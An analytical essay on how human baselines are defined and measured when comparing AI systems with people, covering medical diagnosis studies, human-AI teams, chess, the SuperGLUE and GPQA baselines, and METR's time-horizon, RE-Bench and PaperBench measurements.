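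A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, let some doctors use reference materials, which the earlier version had banned. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), doctors with these materials got about 36% of the journal's cases right, doctors without them got 22%, and MAI-DxO, now running on GPT-5, got 83%. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike, the materials raised doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points. That reduced MAI-DxO's lead by about a quarter, from 61 points to 47, and the ratio of its accuracy to the doctors' from 3.8 to 2.3. The headline's "up to 4 times" therefore applies only to the comparison with doctors who had no reference materials.

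The new study also used 325 emergency admissions, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports 80.3% accuracy on these cases for the machine and 46.8% for doctors who could consult digital reference libraries.

The doctors were still generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases as complex as the journal's, as Inc. Russia noted. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* also pointed out that the exchanges were simulated in writing and that the emergency cases were a selection of records with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, in which patients will receive usual care, including specialist consultations, while MAI-DxO makes recommendations in parallel. Comparing its advice with the decisions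 of doctors who have all their normal resources would answer most of the criticism about aids.

AI systems can use aids too. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 got 72% of the journal's cases right with a short prompt and nearly 87% inside MAI-DxO. The extra software raised that model's score about as much as reference materials raised the doctors' scores, so a definition has to specify which aids both the AI and the humans may use.

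### A baseline that rises with each release

A rule that lets people use their "normal tools" will eventually let them use AI. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026), a summary for clinicians of a study in *Science*, already suggests that advanced language models may be good enough to give second opinions. A rule that allows internet access also allows AI help once search engines include AI-written summaries.

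If people may use the newest AI, the human baseline rises whenever a company releases a better model. In this invented example, a doctor and three successive versions of an AI take the same test.

| Score (invented) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Doctor without AI | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Doctor with version 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Doctor with the newest version | 50 | 66 | 82 |

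The AI beats the unassisted doctor immediately. When version 2 of the AI comes out, it beats a doctor who uses version 1. Although the AI's score has doubled, it still has not beaten a doctor who uses the newest version.

*From AGI to ASI* considers the extreme case, in which people may use any technology they can invent. They could then match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no machine could ever pass a test that required outperforming them.

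The paper limits its group of experts to the tools and accumulated culture of 2010, such as its textbooks and methods of education. The group can use the internet and search engines but not modern language models. According to the paper, such a group couldn't build a superintelligence in the ten years it is given, so the standard stays the same however good AI becomes.

A complete freeze works in a thought experiment but would spoil many real tests. Microsoft's set of cases includes Covid-19 pneumonia, which a doctor limited to the medicine of 2010 could never diagnose. In a real test, it makes more sense to freeze only the AI systems and let people use current knowledge. The tester then has to keep the old AI running. Because companies withdraw models from sale, the safest choice is a model whose files anyone can download and store.

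A frozen baseline also becomes less informative as it ages. An employer deciding in 2040 whether to keep its staff may learn very little from the fact that an AI can outperform people using the tools of 2010, because its staff will have much better tools.

### Whether the AI does as well alone

*From AGI to ASI* rejects a "human obsolescence" definition, in which a superintelligence performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. This definition lets the people use the AI under test. It solves the moving-target problem because any improvement in the AI raises both sides of the comparison.

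This bar is probably higher than the frozen one. If people who work with an AI can always leave it to work alone when they have nothing to contribute, the combination never does worse than the AI, and it does better whenever people can improve on the AI's work in any part of the task. An AI therefore passes only when people can't improve on any part of its work. In the invented example, Version 3 scores 80 and a doctor without AI scores 36, but a doctor who uses Version 3 scores 82, so it hasn't quite passed.

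The gap between the two bars could be much wider than two points. If people can use AI to greatly extend their abilities, a machine might outperform every organisation that works without AI and still do better with people than alone. This is one of the two reasons *From AGI to ASI* keeps the frozen definition.

The paper's other reason, that people may wrongly think humans would be obsolete, is an objection to the name. A forecaster could avoid the misunderstanding by calling the same test "no gain from human help". The test is still a poor definition of superintelligence, because it measures only how much people add to the machine's performance. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies just as well without a mathematician's help. Very simple machines will therefore pass the test unless it covers a wide range of difficult tasks. However, how much people add is the right measure for someone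 who wants to know when employers will stop adding people to an AI's work.

### Do people still add anything?

The argument that the second bar is higher assumes that people know when to leave the AI alone, but experiments suggest that they often don't. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 measurements of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, so that they could compare results from different tasks.

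| Comparison | Average difference (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that require a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that create something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did clearly worse on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. On creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better on average, but that result comes from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

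One series of experiments illustrates why the relative ability of people and AI matters. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. It also classified pictures of birds with 73% accuracy, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

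The hotel result also shows a flaw in using the obsolescence test in practice. That AI would pass because people made its results worse, yet it misjudged more than a quarter of hotel reviews and is far from superintelligent. Almost any AI can seem not to need people if the team is badly organised. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Together, they found a small gain, again too uncertain to rule out chance.

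*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* warns that most of these experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and that their results varied enormously. Studies of language models in medicine have so far reached a similar conclusion. In one trial described in the paper, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians who used AMIE did worse than AMIE alone. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a slightly better result for doctors, from a trial with five patient cases that called for decisions about what to do next. The 46 doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, which outscored another 46 doctors with internet search and medical references. Doctors did not improve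 on the AI's score in any of the three studies, but all three used written cases, where a doctor can't examine a patient or notice that the notes are wrong.

Access to AI can lower a human baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early that year. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A tester who wants the strongest human performance should therefore measure people both with and without AI instead of assuming that more help raises the score. The tools have improved, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

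### Human-computer chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, a leading grandmaster, in a match in León, Spain, in which both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With machines to catch tactical mistakes, much of the difference between the two players disappeared.

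In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any mixture of people and computers, and mixed teams did better than the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov attributed their success to skill in directing the machines, and concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer.

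Chess computers had therefore beaten the best human player by 1997 but still gained from human help eight years later, which supports the view that the obsolescence bar is the higher of the two. Programs have since become so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrules the program during an ordinary game usually makes the position worse.

It is harder to tell whether people still add anything when they have days to consider each move. International correspondence chess allows computer help, and nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, so better human guidance can't show up in the results. Any obsolescence test would have the same problem on tasks where the AI already scores close to the maximum.

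### Wording for each option

Each example wording below completes this sentence: "On a fixed set of unpublished cases, the AI makes the correct diagnosis more often than the median practising general physician who…" Using unpublished cases removes Microsoft's main reason for banning search. A full definition would also give both sides a time limit and list the AI's tools, including any software that coordinates several copies of it.

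| Aids allowed | Model wording |
|---|---|
| None | "…works from memory, without notes, reference works, software, internet access or advice from other people." |
| Ordinary tools | "…uses the reference works, patient records and software on the attached list, which describes normal practice in 2026 and excludes AI that suggests diagnoses." |
| Internet | "…uses those tools and any website, with chatbots and AI-generated search summaries blocked." |
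| AI of a fixed year | "…uses those tools, any website, and the AI systems on the attached list in the versions on sale on 31 December 2025, or works without AI if that gives a higher score." |
| Latest AI | "…uses those tools, any website, and any AI system on public sale on the day of the test, apart from the one under test." |

The last wording leaves out the AI under test because including it would turn the comparison into an obsolescence test. That test needs its own definition: "When a team of ten specialists works with the AI, and may accept its answers unchanged, the team's score is less than one percentage point above the AI's score alone." Anyone who uses this definition should also set a minimum score for the AI and choose cases hard enough to leave room for improvement.

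## Measuring people on short tests

A definition that specifies the people and their tools still needs a human score for the AI to beat, and getting one requires testing people. This is easiest when each question takes minutes, because a tester can put a hundred questions to dozens of people for a few thousand dollars. Even so, published baselines are often poor. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found only two to four scores for most of the human groups on its list, from studies that differed widely in sample size, incentives, time limits and tools. It cites Wei and colleagues, who published a checklist for human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI.

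| Step | Typical fault | Sign of it in a published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Define the population | "Humans" could mean anyone | No qualifications, country or number of people |
| Recruit | Testers take whoever is easy to reach | Students or crowd workers stand for "people" |
| Screen | The qualifying test changes the population | No figure for how many people failed it |
| Instruct | People start cold on a task the AI has trained for | No guidelines or practice questions |
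| Pay | Low pay rewards speed over care | No hourly rate |
| Set a time limit | People have to rush | No figure for minutes per question |
| Match the questions | People and AI take different tests | Different numbers or formats of questions |
| Report uncertainty | The gap could be due to chance | A single percentage with no margin of error |

### The people behind SuperGLUE

Many of these faults appear in SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark of ten English language tasks. By 2023 seven systems ranked above its human baseline, and the best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to find out how the benchmark's developers had measured the people. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

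For six of the tasks, the developers hired crowd workers, gave them 30 practice examples per task, and admitted only those who scored at or above the median on them. This removes careless workers but also changes the comparison class from typical crowd workers to the better half of them. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, workers had to get at least 65% of 20 practice questions right. If the two answers are equally common, someone who guesses has about a 13% chance of passing.

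Instructions also varied. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human participants were not dictionary experts and were deliberately given no list of the word's meanings. The top systems in the table had been trained specifically for these tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues also found that other developers often didn't report how many people they used, those people's backgrounds, or the guidelines they followed.

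Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on the six tasks with a practice round, and one task had no published rate. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the low pay on the reading task may help explain why systems beat people by so much there. This is plausible but untested, because nobody ran the same task at two rates, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as pay.

Time limits can matter as much. Workers on SQuAD, another reading benchmark, were advised to finish five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. Pay for the science benchmark GPQA averaged close to $100 an hour, with large bonuses for correct answers, and the skilled non-experts who tried its questions spent over 35 minutes on each. Tables list both results as "human performance", although one group had nearly 90 times as long per question.

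### Guessers and chatbot users

Some people click through a paid test without reading it. If a share *g* of the sample guesses, the measured score is

measured score = (1 − *g*) × careful score + *g* × chance score.

Suppose people who answer carefully score 90% on a test with four options per question, but a fifth of the sample guesses at random. The measured score is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25, or 77%. An AI that scores 80% beats this baseline but scores below the people who answered carefully. Tedeschi and colleagues note that careless answers often result from pressure to keep costs down.

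Workers who paste the questions into a chatbot raise the measured human score if the chatbot is better at the test than they are. This effect has grown as models have improved. On GPQA Diamond, the 198-question set that most developers use, skilled non-experts scored 21.9%. If one in ten of them had secretly used GPT-4, which scored 39% on GPQA in 2023 according to OpenAI, the measured score would have risen to about 24%. With a 2026 model that scores 95%, the same amount of cheating would raise it to about 29%.

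A qualifying test increases the share of chatbot users in the final sample. If a tenth of applicants use a good chatbot and only the top half qualify, nearly all the chatbot users will get in, and they will make up about a fifth of those admitted. Bonuses for correct answers encourage effort, but they also reward people for getting answers from a chatbot.

Guessers lower the average score and chatbot users raise it, so the two can also cancel out, leaving an average that looks right even though their individual scores are wrong. A tester can check for this by giving a random part of the sample the test under supervision, without phones, and comparing the average and spread of their scores with those of people who took it at home. If a paper relied on unsupervised online workers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and doesn't mention chatbots, readers have no reason to think that anyone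 checked.

### Matching the questions and the scoring

Tedeschi and colleagues call it the most glaring problem with SuperGLUE that people and systems took different tests. Systems answered every question, while people answered 300 of 1,400 on the word-meaning task, 500 of 3,000 on the sentence task, and only 100 on each of six others. But the developers chose those questions at random, which favours neither side on average and mainly makes the human score less certain. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

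±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

People scored 89% on 100 of SuperGLUE's yes-or-no questions, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. Its 3.4-point lead could be due to chance in which 100 questions people were given.

This margin covers only the choice of questions. Differences between people add more uncertainty, which extra questions can't remove. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list, the human score of 40% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, came from one computer science PhD student. Another entry, a perfect score on a visual test, came from three volunteers. AI results often lack error margins too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results.

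A difference in question format is worse than a smaller sample because it favours one side. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asks for the single correct option. The model scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's developers recommend, which asks for every correct option, virologists scored 22.1% and o3 scored 44%. Comparing the virologists' 22.1% with the 59% gives o3 a lead of 37 points instead of 22.

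The easier version also hid progress between models. OpenAI's older o1 model had scored 59% on it too, but only 35% on the harder version. Reed and colleagues have the same mismatch in a chart of their own, which adds expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They disclose under the chart that the virologists took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one.

The human baseline also depends on how people's answers are combined. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, whereas the word-meaning task averaged individual scores and got 80%. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would raise the score by less than that, but the result would still measure a group rather than an individual. The method used in the first version of SQuAD could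 instead lower the human score. It treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the truth, so a person could lose marks for choosing a different but acceptable phrase.

### When people disagree with the answer key

People can also lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. One SuperGLUE question asks which factors change the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a person can match it on both only by contradicting themselves. A system trained on similar questions may do better because it can pick up accidental patterns in how the question writers worked. Tedeschi and colleagues looked for such errors in tasks where people had done suspiciously badly, so their examples don't show how common the errors are.

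In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on social, moral and common-sense reasoning to 117 people, who were paid $15 an hour. On average, people's answers matched the benchmarks' answer keys 69.7% of the time.

| Benchmark | Answers that matched the key |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
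| Irony | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Typical social situations | 68% |
| Supportive or unsupportive language | 45% |

The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. One question on that test asked people to judge the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." On average, they rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the answer key labels it unsupportive. An AI that always agreed with the key would get a perfect score, far above the human baseline, by disagreeing with most people about what sounds supportive.

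Ying and colleagues propose using people's own answers as the standard, including how much those answers vary. That makes sense for judgements of humour or morality, which have no independent right answer. It would be a mistake in chemistry, where most people can be wrong, and Ying and colleagues limit their proposal to tests of whether a machine resembles people. Their exact percentages also need some caution, because participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 instead of choosing an option, the researchers had to convert each position into an answer, and each question got only about ten responses.

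### Which experts did o1 beat?

In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its o1 model, which scored 77.3%, was the first to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. Whether that score beats human experts depends on which experts it is compared with and which questions are counted.

GPQA's developers asked two experts in the relevant field to answer each question another expert had written. Across all the questions collected, their answers matched the writer's 65% of the time. The other 35% were a mixture of faulty questions and experts' errors. For about a quarter of these mismatches, the developers found comments in which the expert described making a mistake. Counting these answers as matches gives 65 + 35/4, or about 74%.

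The 74% figure is an estimate of how many of the questions have an answer that experts agree on, not a score that anyone achieved. It is therefore closer to a ceiling for the test than to a measure of human performance. An AI that scores higher gains the extra marks mainly by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

The Diamond set removes most of the doubtful questions by keeping only those that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other missed through a clear mistake. The original experts scored 81.2% on this set, but the selection rule raised their score and guaranteed that it would be at least 50%. In an extreme case, if each expert had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly and the developers kept only the questions both got right, the original experts would score 100% on those questions, while new experts would still score 65%.

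The experts OpenAI recruited had no part in selecting the questions, so their 69.7% is the fairer estimate in that respect. But OpenAI describes them only as "experts with PhDs". The 11.5-point gap between the two groups could come partly from question selection and partly from OpenAI's recruits being less specialised, less well paid or more hurried. Readers can't tell these explanations apart without the details listed in baseline checklists.

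| People | Questions | Score | Is o1's 77.3% higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | Diamond | 21.9% | Yes |
| Original experts | All questions collected | 65% | Yes, but o1 took a different set |
| Original experts, excusing mistakes they described | All questions collected | 74% | Yes, but o1 took a different set |
| OpenAI's experts | Diamond | 69.7% | Yes |
| Original experts | Diamond | 81.2% | No |

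Even o1's lead over OpenAI's own experts, 7.6 points on 198 questions, is less secure than it looks. If one expert answered each question, and the two scores are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points either way. Comparing o1 and the experts question by question would probably narrow the margin, but that requires the experts' individual answers. o1's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If OpenAI's experts did equally well in all three subjects, o1 outscored them only in physics.

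OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". But in the first paragraph of the announcement, OpenAI said the model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on these problems, without specifying whose accuracy it meant.

Later users have mixed up the baselines. *GPQA*, a page in Inspect Evals' library of ready-made AI tests, gives expert accuracy as 65% in its introduction and as 69.7% "from the paper" in its notes, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab attributes the second figure to experts recruited by OpenAI. The same page reports 65.2% for GPT-5.1, which is just above the first figure and below the second. OpenAI has since cited an "expert baseline of 70%" when describing GPQA's release in 2023, although it had not yet tested its own experts at that time.

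The choice of human baseline no longer affects whether the leading models pass. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists several models at about 95% in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the benchmark clearly saturated. The choice still affects when AI passed the experts. A new baseline would be cheap compared with the models. At $100 an hour and 15 minutes per question, one expert answer to each of the 198 questions would cost about $5,000.

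### What AI companies disclose

Readers can catch these faults only if developers describe their baselines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, developers should report any differences between the test people took and the one the AI took. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, settled their disagreements with a third colleague, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those were met in full.

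Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, at least in part. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question or a full account of how the developers prompted the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test without margins of error. Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, so a reader of the Gemini report could see that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not whether it had outscored virologists.

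STREAM covers only what developers report, not how well they tested. A developer could meet its criteria on human baselines with three volunteers if it described them fully.

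## Measuring people on work that takes hours, weeks or longer

A single attempt at a month-long software project would cost about $24,000, nearly five times the $5,000 or so needed to get one expert answer to each question on GPQA Diamond. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counts a month as 167 working hours and puts an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on salaries at Google. If half of all attempts fail, getting three successes on each of 30 such projects would take about 180 attempts and cost about $4.3 million.

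Human baselines become scarce as tasks get longer, and cost is only one reason. Long tasks often need specialists, and few specialists are free for a month. Many people give up partway through. A finished project can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so marking it takes time and judgement. Someone who already knows a project can do in minutes what takes a skilled newcomer hours, so it's unclear whose time should count.

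### How METR times people

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that depends on such baselines. It is the length of the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take people a second or two. Another, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

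For most tasks of a minute or more, METR gets from human attempts to an AI's horizon in five steps:

1. METR hires professionals in the relevant field. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.
2. They work in the same computing environment as the AI. METR records their screens and sound to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people.
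3. A program scores each result against a target. METR keeps the times of attempts that reach the target and discards the rest.
4. The geometric mean of the remaining times becomes the length of the task. If three people took one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. One very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average.
5. The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the tasks.

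If *h* is the AI's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task in human time, the curve is

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β,

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, success and failure are equally likely. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the difference is fivefold, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

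The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An AI typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results. A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, where horizons grew similarly but differed greatly in length.

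### What happens to failed attempts

People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks of a minute or more, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks. The success rate on the longer tasks was often below half.

METR discarded the failures because it would have needed far more attempts to work out how the chance of success rises with time on each task, and because many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early so that they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

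Discarding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed a long time are more likely to fail. Suppose five people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish, in one, two and four hours, and the other two are still working when time runs out. METR's method, which discards the failures, rates this as a two-hour task. But the median time for all five is four hours, however long the other two would have needed. The median works only if more than half of the attempts succeed, and it would mislead if the two failures were people who got bored and quit after ten minutes. If testers publish when each failed attempt ended, readers can judge which figure to use.

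Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for people, counting failures as they do for AI. It came out at about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes in the same paper, so by this measure it had already overtaken the professionals who supplied the times. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low, and they advise against comparing it directly with the AI figures. That objection is fair, but the usual method is biased the other way, because it leaves out people's failures. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take two hours for the people who complete them.

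### Contractors and maintainers

METR's times come from people who were new to each task. To find out how much this matters, METR recorded how long the maintainers of one of its own software projects, the programmers who look after its code, took to fix five real issues, and had hired contractors attempt the same issues. One issue contained two separate jobs, making six in total, and four of the six have times for both groups.

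| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's time ÷ maintainer's | Contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | Ready to use |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | About 5.5 | Needed changes before use |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 14 | Ready to use |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | About 18.5 | Usable, with small faults |

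Kwa and colleagues summarise the contractors as taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. For all four jobs together, the maintainers needed 35 minutes and the contractors 356, or about ten times as long. The sample is tiny, with one contractor time per job, and the job that took a maintainer longest, at 235 minutes, has no contractor time. The ratios understate the maintainers' advantage, since two of the contractors' four fixes weren't as good.

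Three AI models from 2024 attempted the same jobs, and their results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. But contractors often lacked knowledge of the project's tools, whereas the models had that knowledge and handled the wider context of the code poorly. If later models improve in only one of these areas, contractor time may no longer be a good guide to what they can do.

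METR therefore describes its horizons as closer to the work of a new hire or freelancer than to that of an experienced employee. At the ratios in the table, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer roughly 6 to 22 minutes, a large enough difference to change a forecast date. The ratios are probably smaller for METR's main tasks, which it designed to need little background knowledge.

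A definition of a milestone for long tasks should therefore specify how well the people compared with the AI know the project. An employer thinking of replacing its own programmers needs a comparison with maintainers, while someone choosing between an AI and a freelancer for a one-off job needs one with contractors.

### Estimates in place of measurements

METR has no usable human times for many long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 have measured human times, compared with six of the 14 before. METR estimated the rest from evidence such as how long its testers took when they checked a task under looser conditions and how long people took on similar tasks.

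These estimates matter most for the strongest models, because only long tasks can show where they start to fail. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. The range accounts for chance in the selection of tasks and in the AI's attempts, but not for errors in the human times, so the true uncertainty is wider.

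METR said in January that it was working on ways to measure stronger models. It was still using the January suite in May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

There is a little evidence on how accurate expert estimates are. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its contractors try six of the problems.

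| Annotators' estimate | Single figure METR derived from it | Contractors' measured times | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 problems) | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours (2 problems) | 120 minutes | Between 2 and 3 hours | 131.6 minutes |

The contractors took about eight times as long as METR's estimate for the short problems, but only slightly longer than its estimate for the others. The annotators had in mind someone who knew the code, which probably explains part of the gap on the short problems. Six problems are far too few to establish how accurate such estimates are, and none took more than about three hours.

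Even so, errors like these can distort a trend. Claude 3 Opus, an early 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes on METR's own tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's later o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The time estimates for the easy problems were too short, which made older models look weaker and progress look faster. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

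The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 20 hours for its simulated attack on a company network is also an estimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task, The Last Ones, as a chain of 32 steps that ends with the theft of data from a protected database. An estimate can distinguish a 20-hour task from a 20-minute one, but it can't support a claim that an AI has reached a 20-hour standard rather than a 10-hour one. Reports of the result should therefore say that experts "would need an estimated 20 hours", not that they "take 20 hours".

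### RE-Bench and the effect of a time limit

Timing people until they reach a target gives no usable measurement for those who never reach it. A tester can instead give everyone the same number of hours and compare what they achieve. RE-Bench does this with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large experiment. Human experts had eight hours per problem and aimed for the highest score. They were assisted humans because they could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues caution may have raised their scores.

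Whether AI had overtaken experts at this work depended on the time allowed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but that the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Each expert was limited to eight hours, so the 32-hour human result must combine several attempts and is weak evidence of what one person would achieve in 32 consecutive working hours.

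Those results come from AI systems of 2024. Kwa and colleagues later counted how often newer models reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it in 11% of attempts, and o3, from 2025, in 40%. If the experts' scores were spread evenly around their average, about half of the experts would have reached it, so o3 was not far behind. METR now considers the suite that includes the RE-Bench problems unreliable for the strongest models, so the human lead at 32 hours is no longer evidence of what AI can't do.

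### PaperBench's doctoral researchers

OpenAI's *PaperBench* measures progress over a longer period. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. For a human baseline, they recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants were assigned the papers they felt most confident about.

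The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. They recorded their hours, including time when their experiments ran unattended. After a week, Starace and colleagues graded all the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue. This saved a lot of money, but the best attempt after one week might not have been the best after four.

OpenAI's o1 model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. After 48 hours, the best human attempts on three of the papers averaged 41.4% of the available marks, compared with 26.6% for o1. (The human attempt on the fourth paper ended at 24 hours.) The human figure is for the best of three well-matched specialists with AI assistance, while the o1 figure is an average over repeated runs. Using o1's best run on each paper would have narrowed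 the gap.

Newer systems score higher on the full set of 20 papers. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each system 24 hours per paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5%, and their own system, which coordinates several specialised agents, averaged 33.7%.

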